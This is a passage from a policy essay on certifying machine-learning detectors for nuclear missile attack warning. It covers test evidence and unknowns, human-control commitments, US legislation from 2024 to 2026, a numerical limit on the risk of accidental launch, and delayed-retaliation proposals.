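| Permitted use | Officers may use it as advice if they also have the direct satellite and radar feeds. Nobody may use it to discard data before officers see them or to start an action automatically. |
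| Shown on peacetime data | It reported no raids in 30 years of recordings that its developers had not used, or in two years of silent running. At 95 per cent confidence, it raises fewer than about one false alarm a decade in similar conditions. Only one of the 32 years included a serious crisis, so the limit for crises is three a year. |
| Shown on proxy launches | It missed three of 600 missile tests and space launches. If those launches were independent, it misses no more than about 1.3 per cent of similar ones, at 95 per cent confidence. It reported all four large conventional salvos on record, which shows only that it would report more than 47 per cent of such salvos. |
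| Rests on simulation | It reported 98 per cent of simulated raids that lasted under ten minutes and 71 per cent of longer ones. Engineers have checked the simulated plumes and sensors against real launches. Nobody has checked the raid plans, or what nuclear explosions would do to these satellites. |
| Unknown | The share of nuclear attacks it would report. Its performance while an enemy attacks the sensors. Whether officers would believe it. |
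| Outside its task | It does not judge whether a missile is nuclear or whether a launch was deliberate. |
| Expiry | The certificate lapses when developers retrain the model, when engineers change a sensor, or after two years. |

This detector has no overall recall figure, though a reader in a hurry may mistake the 98 per cent for one. An official who can't approve a detector without that figure should refuse to approve this one.

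CNAS also wants the Pentagon to give developers and testers common, validated simulation tools. This would save money and avoid some amateurish simulators. But if the developers of this detector trained it on the same raid simulator that the testers used, the simulation row should include that fact.

The evidence in the certificate would justify giving officers the detector as an extra check on launches. It would not justify removing the radar check, reducing the number of officers, or expecting a president to decide faster, because each of those changes would rely on the row marked "Unknown".

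### Who would accept it?

Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in 2019 that he strongly supported military AI but hesitated over using it in nuclear command and control. He was talking about command and control in general, and he might not have objected to every use in missile warning.

The best argument for keeping machine learning out of attack warning altogether is that the benefit looks modest and nobody can measure the possible harm. Even Sankaran expects AI to bring only incremental gains in speed and data processing, because the American network is already highly automated. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) adds that AI decision-support systems create new pathways to nuclear escalation, which the main efforts to reduce military AI risks do not adequately address.

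A ban would still leave officers with the faults of the existing network and, in a large attack, more tracks than they can check. It might also require the Department of Defense to remove software already in use, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. Those may be programs with rules that people wrote, which the department treats as ordinary software when testing. A ban could reasonably allow such programs and prohibit software that learns its rules from data.

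Lin (2025), writing in the Texas National Security Review, would allow AI in the nuclear enterprise under five principles, including meaningful human control and limits that a country imposes on itself. He sees benefits in predictive maintenance and operational planning. American officers quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* would go further and use AI to process intelligence and speed up decisions. They would keep people in the loop or at least "on the loop", supervising and able to intervene.

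An advantage of narrow tasks is that people can often check the model's answers. If a model predicts that a radar's cooling pump will fail within a month, engineers can open the pump and look. In missile warning, testers can compare a predicted impact point with the actual one.

But a model with a narrow task can still cause errors elsewhere in the system. If a model on a satellite only separates missile plumes from fires, but labels a real plume as a fire and discards it, the launch never reaches the officers or the software that counts missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI across the command network could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. General Anthony Cotton, who favoured using AI to modernise that network when he led US Strategic Command, also called for research into how errors might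 cascade through it. The satellite model would be much easier to defend if it labelled heat sources and passed them all on.

Others hope machine learning would make nuclear war less likely. Messmer argues that AI in early warning could recognise patterns faster than people can, giving leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, although she also worries about false alarms that nobody can explain. Sankaran has a similar hope for his adviser. He points out that restraint in past crises came from individuals such as Petrov, who described acting on a gut feeling, and that a country can't rely on having such a person on duty.

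Supporters of this view could point out that nobody has ever validated the existing software on a nuclear attack either. That is a good reason to write the same kind of certificate for the existing network. The "Unknown" row of that certificate would also include the share of nuclear attacks the network would report.

A learned model is not necessarily as trustworthy as the existing warning software. Engineers can check a conventional program line by line, but not a neural network. They also know of mistakes the existing warning system has made over decades, and have corrected many of them. The comparison supports adding a learned model beside the old software, but only weakly supports replacing that software.

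### Does human control solve the problem?

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, note that France, Britain and the United States had submitted a similar document in 2022 as part of the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 2022 commitment was broader in that it covered actions critical to informing a decision on nuclear use, which would include attack warning, as well as actions critical to carrying it out.

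The statement by Biden and Xi is not binding, and Saltini and Pan see no simple way to verify such promises. Messmer would like all nuclear-armed states to make the same commitment, separately if they can't agree on a joint text. But those states might mean different things by it. Governments and experts share no definition of "human control" or "human-in-the-loop", according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) from SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute.

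Congress set a policy on AI and nuclear weapons in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, describes it as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final decision. The text on ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It lists the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision, but not the accuracy of an attack warning.

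President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, changed the emphasis. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises faster adoption of AI systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that the memorandum revoked some of Biden's restrictions and made the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. Being steerable and controllable is useful in a drone, but a warning detector could have both qualities and still report an attack that was not happening.

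In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with a stricter rule, which would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. The bill would create a record of system failures and near misses and give DOT&E new testing duties, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

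U.S. Senator Gillibrand's draft *SAM AI Bill* (2026) counts nuclear command, control and communications among the "high-consequence" uses of AI, a category that would probably cover a warning detector.

MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that in July the House passed its own bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, by 219 votes to 206. A Senate vote to open debate had failed a week earlier. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act.

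These commitments can be worthwhile, but they don't solve the testing problem. They determine who decides to use nuclear weapons, but that person may depend entirely on the warning. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran quotes, wrote that the system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". Human control reduces the risk from a false alarm if the people involved have other evidence and time to examine it, but if a detector misses an attack, they get no warning from it to consider.

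Saltini and Pan want governments to set a numerical limit on risk instead, such as a chance of accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear regulation. In 1986 American regulators set a benchmark of fewer than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Analysts would list the events that could start an accident and estimate the chance that every safeguard fails.

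For a warning detector, the calculation might start with one false alarm a century. Suppose that the radar fails to expose it one time in 100, that the crew then fails to catch it one time in 100, and that leaders who believe it order a launch one time in ten. The annual chance of an accidental launch is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 10^{-7},$$

which is exactly 1 in 10 million. If the crew accepts 65 per cent of the false alarms that reach it, as the students did with wrong advice, the figure rises to about 1 in 150,000. The exercise is useful because it shows planners how much depends on the crew.

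The final number is much less trustworthy. Showing it directly would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch, and most of its components are guesses about events that have hardly ever happened. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate by themselves. Their limit also covers only accidental launches, so a detector that never reported anything would easily meet it.

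*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) proposes letting a president respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike, which could be cancelled if the warning proved false. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, calls this "decide under attack". Under the existing option to launch under attack, planners assume about 30 minutes from warning to impact. The launch sequence takes at least five of those minutes, which leaves at most 25 for detection, assessment, communication and a decision.

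A delay before retaliating would make both of the detector's errors less dangerous. After a false alarm, officers could wait to see whether anything exploded. After a missed attack, the surviving forces could still retaliate, and Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survive a first strike. The president must still be able to cancel the order during the delay. An enemy might fake a warning across several systems, wait for the delayed order, then cut communications so that nobody could call it off. Falcone and colleagues reply that other ways of sending the cancellation would probably still work, since no real attack would have destroyed them.
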